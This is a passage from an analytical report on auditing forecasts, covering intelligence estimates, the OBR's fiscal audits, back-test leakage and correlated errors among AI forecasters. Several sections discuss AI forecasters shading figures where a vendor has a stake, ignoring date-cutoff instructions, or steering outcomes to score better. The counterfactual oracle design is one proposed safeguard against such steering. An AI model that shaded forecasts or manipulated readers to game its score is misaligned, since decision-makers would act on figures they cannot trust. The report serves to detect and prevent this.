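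In a report the CIA later released, Team B made a good criticism of the official analysts. It accused them of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, and pointed out that the estimates of the 1960s had been too low. But Team B's own estimates were too high. It expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, and they had 235. According to Garthoff, it also treated the lack of evidence for a new Soviet way of detecting submarines as a worrying sign, so finding no evidence could not show Team B that it was wrong.

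Dissents have a mixed record. The Army and Navy were closest on the missile gap, but the Air Force's high forecasts were closer in the 1960s, when the official ones were too low. Even the Air Force's 1964 forecast of 600 to 900 Soviet ICBMs by 1970 was far below the real number. An agency that always dissents in the direction that suits its budget will sometimes be right, so readers can learn whether it has any skill only by scoring its dissents over many years. To do that, they have to see the dissents, and most senators in 2002 did not.

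Written standards are meant to reduce vague wording. In 1951 Kent's office reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia, and Kent found that colleagues who had approved the phrase had very different odds in mind. A 2004 law required common standards for American analysts. The current directive, from 2015, defines "likely" as 55 to 80 per cent and requires analysts to explain their uncertainty and any change from earlier judgements. These rules make a forecast easier to score, but they would not have exposed Curveball.

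An intelligence agency can score its own forecasts without making them public. In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them well calibrated, if slightly too cautious. Other agencies could publish such scores without revealing the questions. But the scores would mostly reflect forecasts of ordinary political events, and would be a poor guide to how well an agency can warn of a surprise attack.

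### AI forecasting in defence and intelligence

Between 2019 and 2021, American intelligence officers in Afghanistan ran Raven Sentry, a system that used weather, news, satellite images and records of past violence to predict insurgent attacks. Thomas Spahr, an army colonel, wrote in 2024 that it was about 70 per cent accurate, which was similar to human analysts, and much faster. That figure does not separate missed attacks from false alarms. It also comes from a war where attacks were common, so it is a poor guide to warnings about rare events.

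In January 2025 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built a tool that lets analysts question simulated versions of foreign leaders, to help predict how those leaders will behave. In March the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave Scale AI a contract for Thunderforge, a system for planning operations and running AI war games. The American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific were to use it first. In December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a site that offers a version of Google's Gemini to about three million staff and contractors.

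These are tools for planning, simulation and general office work, not dedicated probability forecasters, and the announcements gave no forecasting scores. But an officer can ask a general chatbot for the chance of a blockade next year and paste the answer into a briefing. The commander who reads it may not know that the number came from a chatbot, or how many times the officer asked.

### Which remedies work for AI

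Written standards are the easiest remedy to apply. An agency can require every AI forecast to include a probability, a date and a way to decide whether it came true. Before connecting a forecasting system to any alert, the agency should measure its false alarm rate as well as the share of attacks it catches. Running the system on 100 countries for ten years would produce the 1,000 years in the table, with about ten attacks if each country faced the same 1 per cent annual risk. That sample is still small and the countries would differ, but it is far better than one country's record. Testing on past crises is less reliable, because the model's training data may include how they ended.

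An agency can now get a rival assessment in minutes by running another model on the same evidence, but it can just as easily repeat Team B's main fault. An official who tells the second model to assume a hostile adversary has decided its answer in advance, much as the organisers of 1976 did by choosing the panel. The agency should settle the models and instructions before anyone sees an answer, and include at least one run that assumes the adversary is afraid.

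Dissenting estimates need protection, because many AI forecasters average several estimates into one. If nine runs put the chance of attack at 5 per cent and one puts it at 60, the average is 10.5 per cent, and the reader never learns that one estimate was far higher. The briefing should show the outlying estimate and its sources, so that an analyst can check whether it rests on a real discovery or a false report.

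AI could make later inquiries into security warnings better than those into the missile gap or Iraq. The analysts who wrote the 2002 estimate on Iraq cannot redo it as if they had never heard of the informant Curveball, but an inspector with access to the original model, instructions and documents could remove one informant's reports, run the forecast many times, and measure how much it had depended on them. This works only if the agency keeps all three, so its contract should stop the supplier from withdrawing the model before an inquiry can use it.

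## Auditing a forecast that may have made itself come true

Most auditors have only old forecasts and their outcomes to compare. A bias may not show in a short record, and a forecast that caused its own result will look accurate however long the record is. An auditor should therefore work in this order: settle the record before the events happen, score it, test it for bias, look for people who gained from the errors, and then check whether the forecasts caused the outcomes.

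### Settling the record in advance

If forecasters can later change what they claim to have predicted, their forecasts will seldom appear wrong. Before the event, the issuer should give someone outside the organization a dated copy of the forecast figure, its assumptions and the source that will be used to check it. If that source is an official statistic, the copy should also name the release that counts, because statisticians revise their figures for years.

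An audit's result also depends on which forecasts are scored. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) covers forecasts for the financial year 2024-25 from one, two and five years earlier. The official five-year forecast dates from March 2020, just before Britain's first lockdown, so the OBR mainly scored the central scenario it published that July instead. That was sensible, and the March comparison is in the supplementary tables, but the OBR made the choice after it knew the results. An office with something to hide could use the same freedom to drop its worst forecast.

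For an AI forecaster, the record should also identify the model version, because a good score from last year's model is weak evidence about this year's.

### The OBR's yearly audit

British law requires the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. In March 2024 it forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion in 2024-25, but actual borrowing was £152 billion. Receipts were almost exactly as forecast, but spending was £64 billion higher. The OBR breaks down each miss by cause, and its figures add up to about £26 billion of extra spending from new policies, £18 billion from inflation and interest rates, £1 billion from changes in how statisticians classify spending, and £19 billion from its own forecasting.

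The audit can help the OBR improve its forecasts. Part of the £19 billion arose because departments spent more of their investment budgets than the OBR expected. It had made the same mistake the year before and is now reviewing its method. But the OBR itself decides how much to attribute to new policies, which it treats as an outside cause. Chancellors choose policies partly in response to the forecast, so an auditor looking for the forecast's influence should study the £26 billion attributed to policy.

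A relatively accurate total can also hide large errors in its parts. The July 2020 scenario underestimated borrowing in 2024-25 by £36 billion, a smaller error than the average outside forecaster's. But it underestimated spending by £216 billion and receipts by £180 billion, and these errors mostly cancelled out.

Comparing forecasts made at about the same time helps separate poor judgement from shocks that nobody foresaw. The OBR publishes this comparison, although it does not always compare well. The table shows its March 2023 forecasts beside the average of outside forecasts from February 2023.

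| Forecast made two years ahead | OBR | Outside average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2024 | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Inflation in 2024 | 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Borrowing in 2024-25, share of GDP | 2.9% | 2.7% | 5.2% |

The outside forecasters did much better on growth and inflation, but nearly everyone misforecast borrowing. The OBR says it underestimated how long inflation would last after the 2022 energy shock.

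### Back-tests that contain the answers

A new AI model has no forecasting record to audit, so its vendor may offer a back-test, in which the model forecasts events that have already happened. The test is worthless if the model learned the answers in training. Economists often try to get around this by telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date, as Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici did in their test of inflation forecasts at the St. Louis Fed.

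Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, checked whether models obey instructions to ignore what they know from after a given date. In one example, they gave a model American growth, inflation and interest rate figures for spring 2005, told it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002, and asked for the interest rate a year ahead. The model cited episodes from the 1990s in its reasoning and answered 5 per cent, the actual rate in May 2006.

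One correct answer can't show whether a model followed the instruction, so the researchers run the same request many times, then repeat it with a false current date long after the model's release, keeping the economic figures and the instruction the same. A model that followed the instruction would give the same spread of forecasts both times, and none of the models they tested did. They add that a model could pass and still be biased, because it may draw on the policy debates and mood of 2005 from its training data without reproducing the interest rate itself. It will have no such background for next year.

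Search engines can also leak later information, even when the user filters by date. *AI forecasting in 2026* did not accept papers claiming that AI had matched superforecasters, because they relied on back-tests, many with acknowledged leaks. The live contests in which AI later came close to matching them don't have this weakness.

The safest method is to score only events that happen after the model's release. But a country publishes only four quarterly growth figures a year, so collecting sixteen takes four years, and by then the model is obsolete.

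Simulations are quicker. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran computer games and a disease model up to a chosen moment, described the situation to 24 language models and asked what would happen next. They then replayed each situation 1,000 times with different random events to get a close estimate of the true probabilities.

In the strategy game Freeciv, the models had to give a figure that the outcome should exceed no more than 25 per cent of the time. At 150 turns ahead, the outcome exceeded it 56 per cent of the time. The same fault appeared in forecasts of real American measles cases from 1928 to 1962, where the outcome exceeded the figure 82 per cent of the time at 20 weeks ahead. The simulated worlds are simpler than the real one, but in this case they exposed a weakness that also appeared with real data.

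### Testing for bias

The simplest test is the average error. If growth forecasts average 2 per cent and growth averages 1.5, the forecaster has been half a point too optimistic. But a forecaster who exaggerates in both directions can have an average error of zero. Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz dealt with this in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* (1969) by fitting a straight line to the record:

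outcome = a + b × forecast + error

If we fit the line outcome = a + b × forecast, an unbiased forecaster has a = 0 and b = 1. Suppose that growth averages 1.5 per cent after forecasts of 1, 2 per cent after forecasts of 2, and 2.5 per cent after forecasts of 3. The average error is zero, but the line has a = 1 and b = 0.5. A reader can therefore correct any new forecast by halving its distance from 2 per cent.

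The line can mislead an auditor when people act on the forecast. In the invented airline case, an airline's chance of survival is 0.2 + 0.6p after the forecaster publishes p. An auditor who fitted the line to many such airlines would find a = 0.2 and b = 0.6 and might conclude that the forecaster exaggerates, when these values reflect how travellers and lenders respond to the forecast.

Some forecasters bias their forecasts on purpose and for good reasons. A finance ministry may lose more from a revenue shortfall than it gains from a windfall, so it forecasts low. In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (2005), Graham Elliott, Ivana Komunjer and Allan Timmermann showed how to infer from a forecaster's record the preferences that would justify it.

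In the simplest version, the harm from an error grows in proportion to its size, but faster in one direction. If each pound of shortfall is four times as bad for the ministry as a pound of windfall, its best forecast is the figure that revenue has a 20 per cent chance of falling below. An auditor can work backwards from the ministry's record. If revenue fell below the forecast in 8 years out of 40, the ministry behaved as though shortfalls were four times as bad.

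The auditor then checks whether this preference explains the whole record. It may if the 8 shortfalls are spread evenly across boom and slow years. If 7 came in the 20 boom years and 1 in the 20 slow years, the ministry probably ignored information it had at the time. The three economists applied their method to IMF and OECD forecasts of budget deficits in seven large economies, and found that allowing errors in one direction to matter more than errors in the other can change whether forecasts pass a test of rationality.

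A legislator can use this test to ask a specific question. If a ministry claims to treat errors in both directions alike, but its record implies that it weighs one kind four times as heavily as the other, it should have to explain why.

### How small a bias an audit can find

An average bias can be distinguished from chance when it is about twice its standard error. If a forecaster's errors have standard deviation s and average bias d, detecting the bias takes (2s ÷ d)² independent forecasts. The table assumes that s is 1 percentage point and that the forecaster publishes twice a year, as the OBR does.

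| Average bias (percentage points) | Forecasts needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 200 |

Even with that many forecasts, the test would miss the bias about half the time. The OBR published 27 forecasts in its first 13 years, enough under these assumptions to reveal a bias of about 0.4 points. The smallest detectable bias is actually larger, because one shock, such as the pandemic, can throw off several forecasts at once. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2023) did find that its forecasts tended to overestimate growth and underestimate borrowing.

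Smaller biases still matter, because growth only 0.1 percentage points a year slower would use up about a third of the headroom in the October 2026 Budget. A forecaster could therefore bias its growth forecast enough to affect a Budget, and an audit of past accuracy would need about two centuries of forecasts to detect the bias.

AI forecasters answer so many questions that an auditor who looks only at the average score will miss shading on a few of them. Suppose a vendor answers 1,000 questions and shades three, reporting 65 per cent when the true chance is 50. Each shaded forecast adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to the expected score, so the average over the 1,000 rises by only 0.00007. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, chance alone will typically move the average by about 0.005, about seventy times as much.

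### Sampling the questions where someone has a stake

An auditor should separately examine the questions where somebody would gain from a particular answer. The auditor must list these questions before seeing the forecasts, and the list should cover the interests of the issuer, its owners, its clients and whoever appoints its staff. Outcomes alone will rarely show whether the forecasts are biased, because an auditor needs about 44 events forecast at 65 per cent to show that such events happen only half the time.

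If the forecaster is an AI, the auditor can rerun the archived system on the original documents. If twenty reruns average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of four points between runs, the average is accurate to within about a point. A published figure of 65 then almost certainly means that somebody changed the number, the instructions or the sources. The auditor can show this for a single question, without waiting for the outcome.

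Rerunning the model reproduces any bias inside it, so to detect bias the auditor needs other forecasters' figures from the same day. If an unbiased vendor differs from the median of those figures on 15 questions where it has a stake, about half the differences should favour its interests. Twelve or more would do so by chance only about 2 per cent of the time.

Logical consistency checks help here too, and they can go beyond asking the opposite question. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), named after sets of bets that are bound to lose money, also tests the probability models give to two events both happening, such as a share's return falling in a given range on each of two days. If a model gives one event 30 per cent and another 40, it cannot consistently give more than 30 per cent to both happening.

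Shading one forecast often makes it inconsistent with related ones. A vendor might put the chance of a merger's approval this year at 65 per cent, but give 25 per cent to approval by June and 25 per cent to approval between July and December. The last two figures should add up to 65. But a careful vendor could shade all three so that they agree, and consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

### Errors that nobody notices

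A forecaster can pass all these tests because the forecasts caused the outcomes. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) describes police captains who receive daily predictions of where crime will be high. A faulty software update makes the predictions random without anyone knowing.

A police captain sends extra officers to the streets where a forecast predicts crime. They record more crime there because more of them are looking, so the predictions seem to come true and the captain keeps trusting them. Another captain uses the predictions only to share out the hardest shifts, without changing how many officers patrol any street. When the predictions fail, this captain has a reason to look for a fault. King and Mertens call the mistakes hidden by the extra patrols "errors without error signals". Self-defeating forecasts cause auditors less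 trouble because they look wrong and somebody investigates.

More accuracy tests will not solve the problem. Perdomo proves that a forecaster who influences outcomes can pass every calibration test, including separate tests for every group of cases, with forecasts that explain none of the differences between outcomes. In the invented bank case, which had several stable forecasts, a forecaster could do this by giving every bank exactly a 50 per cent chance of a run. Half the banks would then have one, so the forecaster would be perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score of 0.25 would be the worst that any single published figure could achieve.

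An auditor has to look beyond the forecasts and their outcomes. If a crime forecast led to extra patrols, the patrols may have changed only the number of crimes on file, so a survey asking residents whether they have been robbed would be a better check than police records. More generally, the people who act on a forecast should not also produce the measurement that confirms it. King and Mertens suggest comparing places that use the predictions with places that do not, though they accept that practical decisions often cannot wait for an experiment.

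A national economy has no such comparison group. In October 2024 the OBR forecast that the economy would grow by 2 per cent in 2025, partly because of a large increase in public spending. It grew by 1.4 per cent. Critics had argued that the OBR underestimates how much spending raises growth. The OBR replies that growth fell short of its forecast by about as much as it had expected the Budget to add, so its estimate of the effect of spending was probably not too low. But it also lists other possible causes, including American trade policy and a shutdown at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, and says it cannot be certain without knowing what would otherwise have happened.

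If the critics are right, the error could also go undetected. A forecast that understates the benefits of spending makes spending look less affordable, and if the chancellor then spends less, the growth that would have shown the forecast was wrong will not happen.

### Conditional forecasts

Conditional forecasts can avoid this kind of feedback under two conditions, set out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025). The forecast must affect the outcome only through the stated action, and nothing else may influence both the action and the outcome. In the school example, a forecast of 80 per cent if schools stay open is reliable only if publishing it does not lead parents to keep their children at home anyway.

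Even when these conditions hold, ordinary scores can reward dishonest forecasts. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, which also applies to a ministry choosing between two training programmes. Programme A has a 50 per cent chance of meeting its target, programme B has a 25 per cent chance, and the ministry will pick whichever has the higher forecast.

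| Report | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Ministry picks | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 25% | A | 0.25 |
| Shaded | 20% | 25% | B | 0.19 |

The forecaster scores better by shading the forecast for A, because B's result is easier to predict. The forecast for B is correct and nobody tests the false one for A, but the ministry's chance of success has halved. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule can prevent this kind of problem in general.

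A ministry can pay the forecaster mainly according to how well the chosen programme turns out, with a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make misleading the ministry worthwhile. To set the bonus, the ministry has to know roughly how much the programmes' results differ. This arrangement also gives the forecaster a stake in the ministry's goals, which the opposition may not share.

Alternatively, the ministry can score only the part of the error that the forecaster could have avoided. For n similar cases with the same forecast, the score is

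(share of cases where the event happened − forecast)² − share × (1 − share) ÷ (n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for luck in a small sample, and the forecaster gains nothing by making events easier to predict. The airline forecaster who publishes 100 per cent raises the chance of survival to 80 per cent and has an expected score of 0.04. Publishing the stable forecast of 50 per cent gives an expected score of 0, the best possible. But the method needs at least two similar cases for each action, so it cannot score a forecast of a single election. It also gives the bank forecaster the same score for publishing 10 or 90 per cent.

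Chan's proposal to penalise misreporting can also reduce shading, but only if the penalty is large. Suppose the true chance of an event is 60 per cent and publishing a forecast moves it halfway towards the published figure. With the ordinary Brier score and an expected penalty equal to the squared gap between the report and 60 per cent, the forecaster does best by reporting 65 per cent. Multiplying the penalty by five lowers the best report to 61 per cent. An auditor can impose this penalty only if they find out what the forecaster believed, which is easier with an archived AI system than with a person.

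None of these methods directly tests the forecast for the programme that the ministry rejected. To test that forecast, the ministry would have to choose between programmes at random in some districts and give more weight to the results of whichever programme it chose less often.

A conditional forecast may also fail to show a legislator what effect a decision would have. Alexander considers whether the American economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer could be yes because a bad economy in 2026 helped the Democrats win, in which case the forecast wouldn't measure the effect of electing them. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells customers to use a different tool when they control the condition themselves, such as how much to fund a project.

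About a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and its experts told Alexander that AI is still worse at them than the top superforecasters. In Freeciv, Lee and colleagues told each model one true fact about the game's future and asked it to revise its forecast. When the fact changed the real probability by more than five points, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 per cent of the time, but often by the wrong amount. On average the revised forecasts were no better than the originals, and none of the 24 models beat a baseline that used only how often similar events happened in other games.

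The models did better in a simulated epidemic, where all 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccination campaign. Lee and colleagues mostly used the lowest reasoning settings, so a specialised system may do better. A buyer should still treat the size of an AI's "if" forecast with more caution than its direction.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

An auditor can rule out public reaction to a forecast if its contents stay secret until after the event. The forecaster can encrypt the forecast and publish only its hash, a short code that does not reveal the contents but lets anyone check later that the file is unchanged. After the event, the forecaster releases the file and the auditor scores it. However, the forecaster and anyone with early access can still act on the forecast, and the public gets no warning. Forecasters who know in advance which forecasts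 will stay sealed can also be honest in those and distort the ones they publish.

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke addressed the last problem in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2018). An oracle, in their sense, is an AI system that only answers questions. Their "counterfactual oracle" writes its forecast before a random draw decides whether anybody will read it. If nobody reads it, the system receives a score based on the outcome. If people do read it, the system receives a fixed amount whatever happens. Suppose one forecast in twenty goes unread. The system's expected reward is then

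0.05 × (its score when nobody reads the forecast) + 0.95 × (a fixed amount).

The system can improve only the first part, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its forecast. It gains nothing by steering its readers. In the epidemic case, where the ministry closes schools only after a high forecast, the system would report an 80 per cent chance that hospitals will overflow. The ministry would then close the schools, and the chance would fall to 20 per cent. The forecast would look badly wrong, even though 80 per cent was the correct chance if the schools had stayed open.

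Withholding one forecast in twenty at random is dangerous in epidemics, because in one out of twenty the ministry would receive no warning and the hospitals would probably overflow. The method is better suited to frequent, low-stakes forecasts, such as weekly demand for a service. If an auditor scores only the withheld forecasts and needs 44 of them to detect a shift from 50 to 65 per cent, the system has to make nearly 900. The draw must also be secret, and withholding a forecast does little good if a rival publishes the same one on the same day.

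Betting on the outcome further weakens a vendor's incentive to forecast honestly. Because only one forecast in twenty is scored, the expected penalty for shading a forecast is a twentieth of what it would be if all were scored. An auditor would still have to examine the vendor's trades.

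## Keeping several independent forecasts

An audit may need decades of forecasts to find a bias, but decisions that depend on a forecast can't wait that long. With an independent forecast made on the same day, a decision-maker can compare the two before acting. If four careful outsiders expect growth of about 1 per cent a year and the official forecaster expects 1.6 per cent, a legislator can ask why before the budget passes. Rival forecasts also reduce each issuer's power if people spread their trust among them, but people have good reasons to follow the best-known one.

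### Why one public forecast gets too much weight

Suppose the central bank forecasts inflation of 3 per cent, while a shop owner's evidence from suppliers and customers suggests 2 per cent. If the two are equally reliable, the owner's best estimate is 2.5 per cent. But the owner also wants to set prices close to those of other shops, whose owners have seen the same forecast.

1. The owner's best estimate is 2.5, so the owner expects other shops' private evidence to average 2.5 as well.
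2. Those shops will combine their evidence with the public 3, so the owner expects their estimates to average 2.75.
3. The other owners are guessing about their competitors too, and every further round of guessing gives a number closer to 3.
4. An owner who cares equally about being right and about matching the others settles on 2.67.

This is the model in Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*. The weight people put on the public forecast is

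a ÷ (a + b(1 − r)).

Here a is the precision of the public forecast (one divided by its error variance), b is the precision of each person's private information, and r, between 0 and 1, is how much people care about matching each other. If a and b are equal, the public forecast gets half the weight when r is 0, two thirds when r is 0.5 and 91 per cent when r is 0.9.

People in the model lean towards the public forecast because that is each person's best choice, not because they are gullible. But one person's gain from matching the others is another's loss, so together they would do better to give the forecast a weight of one half. Private errors cancel out across thousands of people, while an error in the public forecast affects everyone in the same direction. If the central bank shades its forecast up by one point, the average person's figure rises by 0.67 points, instead of the 0.5 it would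 at a weight of one half.

The same formula shows that adding rival forecasts reduces each issuer's influence. If two independent, equally precise and equally prominent forecasts are public and r is 0.5, each gets 40 per cent of the weight. With four, each gets 22 per cent, so an issuer who skews its forecast by one point moves the average person by only 0.22 points. People also rely even less on their private information when there are more public forecasts.

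Morris and Shin also found that making a public forecast more precise can leave people worse off, which many readers took as an argument for central bank secrecy. Svensson's (2006) comment on their paper, *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that this is rare. It can happen only if r is above 0.5 and the public forecast is less than an eighth as precise as one person's private information. A central bank with hundreds of economists is unlikely to forecast that badly. If the two are equally precise, publishing the forecast always leaves people better off than withholding it. When r is 0.5, for example, publication cuts the average squared error from 1 to 0.56. The error would fall to 0.50 if people weighted the forecast properly, so their overreaction loses only a small part of the gain.

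Morris, Shin and Tong, in *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply published with the comment, accepted these conclusions but added two cautions. If people care almost entirely about matching each other, publishing a forecast is better than withholding it only if the forecast is nearly as precise as their private information. The public and the central bank may also share a mistaken conventional wisdom. In one version of the reply's example, people ended up further from the truth with the bank's best estimate than with a forecast that had twice the error variance but whose errors were independent of everyone else's. Svensson answered that publishing the best estimate helps if the bank shares less of the common error.

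The evidence from real forecasts is mixed. Lustenberger and Rossi (2018), in *The Social Value of Information*, tested the model on surveys of interest rate forecasts and found that more precise public information improved welfare in half of the countries. The case for publishing forecasts is still strong, but the model supports having more than one, because competing forecasts reduce each issuer's influence and a less accurate forecast can be useful if its errors differ from the others'.

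### How countries arrange their official forecasts

Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands each have an independent official forecaster. In 11 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, an independent body publishes an alternative to the government's budget forecast, according to Curtice and colleagues.

| Arrangement | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One independent official forecaster | Britain | A single committee's judgement affects every figure |
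| Independent economic forecast, with separate budget forecasts built on it | Netherlands | Both budget forecasts inherit any error in growth |
| Government forecast and an independent rival | United States | Each party can quote the one it prefers |
| Survey of professional forecasters | Euro area | Nobody has to defend the average |
| Scenarios instead of one central number | Parts of the Bank of England's reports | All come from the same author, usually without probabilities |

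Laura van Geest, a former head of the CPB, the Dutch forecasting office, described the Dutch system to the Treasury Committee in May 2026. The government must use the CPB's forecasts of growth, unemployment and interest rates, but it makes its own budget forecast from them. The CPB publishes a budget forecast too, and the two usually differ only slightly. A separate body, the Council of State, judges whether the government is keeping to its fiscal rules. Van Geest thought this made running the CPB easier than running the OBR, because the press is less likely to blame the CPB for a figure it isn't solely responsible for.

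The Dutch timetable also gives outsiders a chance to disagree before ministers decide. The CPB publishes a forecast in spring, which ministers use over the summer, and a draft Budget forecast in August. On Budget day in September, it explains what the new policies have changed. Curtice and colleagues want Britain's OBR to publish its forecast before the Budget's new measures, partly because selective briefings about the numbers already reach the press.

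In the United States, the president's budget office and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) each publish an economic forecast, and neither is the official one. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told a hearing that CBO staff discuss technical matters with civil servants, but that as director he never spoke to the president's budget chief or to political appointees at the Treasury. The CBO also makes its own tax revenue forecasts, and about ten people spend part of their time on them. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility relies on government analysts for much of this work, so its forecasts can contain a department's mistake even though they come from an independent committee.

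Britain has rival growth forecasts, but few for 2029, the year in which its main fiscal rule applies. The Resolution Foundation (2026) counted the outside forecasts that the Treasury had collected since the previous August and found 24 for 2026, 9 for 2027 and 7 for 2029. Banks have less reason to pay for a five-year forecast than for next year's. Morris and Shin's model suggests that people also gain less from doing their own research when they expect everyone to follow the official number.

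Adding people to the committee is a cheaper way to get more than one opinion. The OBR's committee has three members, while nearly three quarters of the OECD fiscal institutions run by a council have at least five. Curtice and colleagues propose adding members to oversee key assumptions. If each member also published a productivity forecast, outsiders could see how close the committee had come to choosing a different number. However, the members would all still use the same models and staff.

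### Whether rival forecasts are more accurate

In *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, Frankel and Schreger (2016) matched official forecasts with the average of private forecasts, made within two months of each other. The table shows how overoptimistic each type was on average.

| Forecast | Official | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Budget balance, one year ahead (% of GDP) | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Budget balance, two years ahead (% of GDP) | 1.06 | 0.58 |
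| Growth, one year ahead (percentage points) | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Growth, two years ahead (percentage points) | 1.24 | 1.11 |

Because of the 2008 crisis, most of these average errors are hard to distinguish from bad luck, but the gap between the official and private forecasts is too large to be chance. When a government was unusually optimistic compared with private forecasters, its forecast was more likely to turn out too optimistic. A legislator can therefore use the gap as a warning on the day the government publishes its budget.

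Government and private forecasts differed most clearly at the European deficit limit of 3 per cent of GDP. Between 1999 and 2007, eurozone governments were very reluctant to forecast that they would exceed it, unlike private forecasters. In 2000 the Greek government forecast a deficit below 2 per cent after one year, below 1 per cent after two and a surplus after three. The actual deficit was between 4 and 5 per cent, and the government repeated the pattern every year for a decade.

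Private forecasts can serve as a check on official ones, but they can also be wrong. *How Accurate Are Private Sector Fiscal Forecasts* found that they too tended to be optimistic about budgets in nine advanced economies between 1993 and 2013. In Frankel and Schreger's figures for Britain, private forecasters did worse than the government at predicting the budget balance one year ahead, though this is based on only 11 observations.

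Independent public forecasters seem to help as well. *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, an earlier paper by Frankel and Schreger, found less bias in the official forecasts of eurozone countries where an independent fiscal institution also provides forecasts, though governments that set up such bodies may have been more careful to begin with. Curtice and colleagues cite studies in which fiscal rules monitored by an independent institution cut borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points. Few of these institutions make the official forecast, so the saving is not evidence for having only one forecaster.

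### How much averaging removes

If N forecasts are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of c, the error variance of their average, as a share of one forecast's, is

c + (1 − c) ÷ N.

More forecasts shrink only the second term. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.6 give 0.6 + 0.04, or 0.64, so averaging them removes 36 per cent of the error variance. A thousand would remove just under 40 per cent.

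| Correlation of errors | Removed by 3 forecasts | Removed by 10 | Removed by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 53% | 72% | 79% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 36% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 18% | 20% |

The formula assumes that the forecasts share no bias. If every forecaster overestimates growth by half a point, the average will be half a point too high.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined Covid-19 forecasts from many teams. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found that the teams' models fell into a few families whose members made almost the same errors, with correlations often above 0.95. The combined forecast improved on the baseline by 34 per cent. If the models' errors had been independent and unbiased, the improvement would have been 97 per cent.

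A buyer should therefore sometimes choose a less accurate forecaster whose errors are less correlated with those of the forecaster it already has. Suppose an office has one forecaster and can add another of equal accuracy whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the first's. The average of the two forecasts has 95 per cent of the first forecaster's error variance. If the office instead adds a forecaster whose error variance is 10 per cent larger but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.4 with the first's, the average has about 73 per cent.

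Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), who work for Mantic, a company that sells AI forecasts, found this with language models in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*. They scored 101 ways of combining five forecasts from a pool of five models, using 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The best team used four models. Removing Grok 4, which ranked third on its own, lowered the team's score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because the two could nearly replace each other. They chose and scored the best team on the same questions, so the exact gains may not last, but the ranking fits the theory.

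Their paper also gives an exact identity, in which the squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the members minus their average squared distance from the average forecast. Suppose two systems forecast 60 and 80 per cent and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast is 10 points from the average of 70, so subtracting 0.01 leaves 0.09, the squared error of a 70 per cent forecast. If both had forecast 70, averaging them would not have reduced the error.

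### Shared errors among AI models

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and calls the models a single oracle with noise. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging all three models would remove only about 15 per cent of the error variance.

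The contrast with humans is exaggerated. Spiro measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so the correlation between errors partly reflects luck that affects every forecaster. Two forecasters who always gave the true probability would have errors with a correlation of 1, although neither had made a mistake. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault. Asking all three would not remove that bias.

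Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of luck because the right answer is fixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote could not identify which model was right.

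*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) focuses on cases where every model in a group is wrong. Users can see that something is wrong if the models' answers differ, but the failure goes unnoticed if they match. Although the paper tests knowledge rather than forecasting, its tests show why agreement between models is weak evidence.

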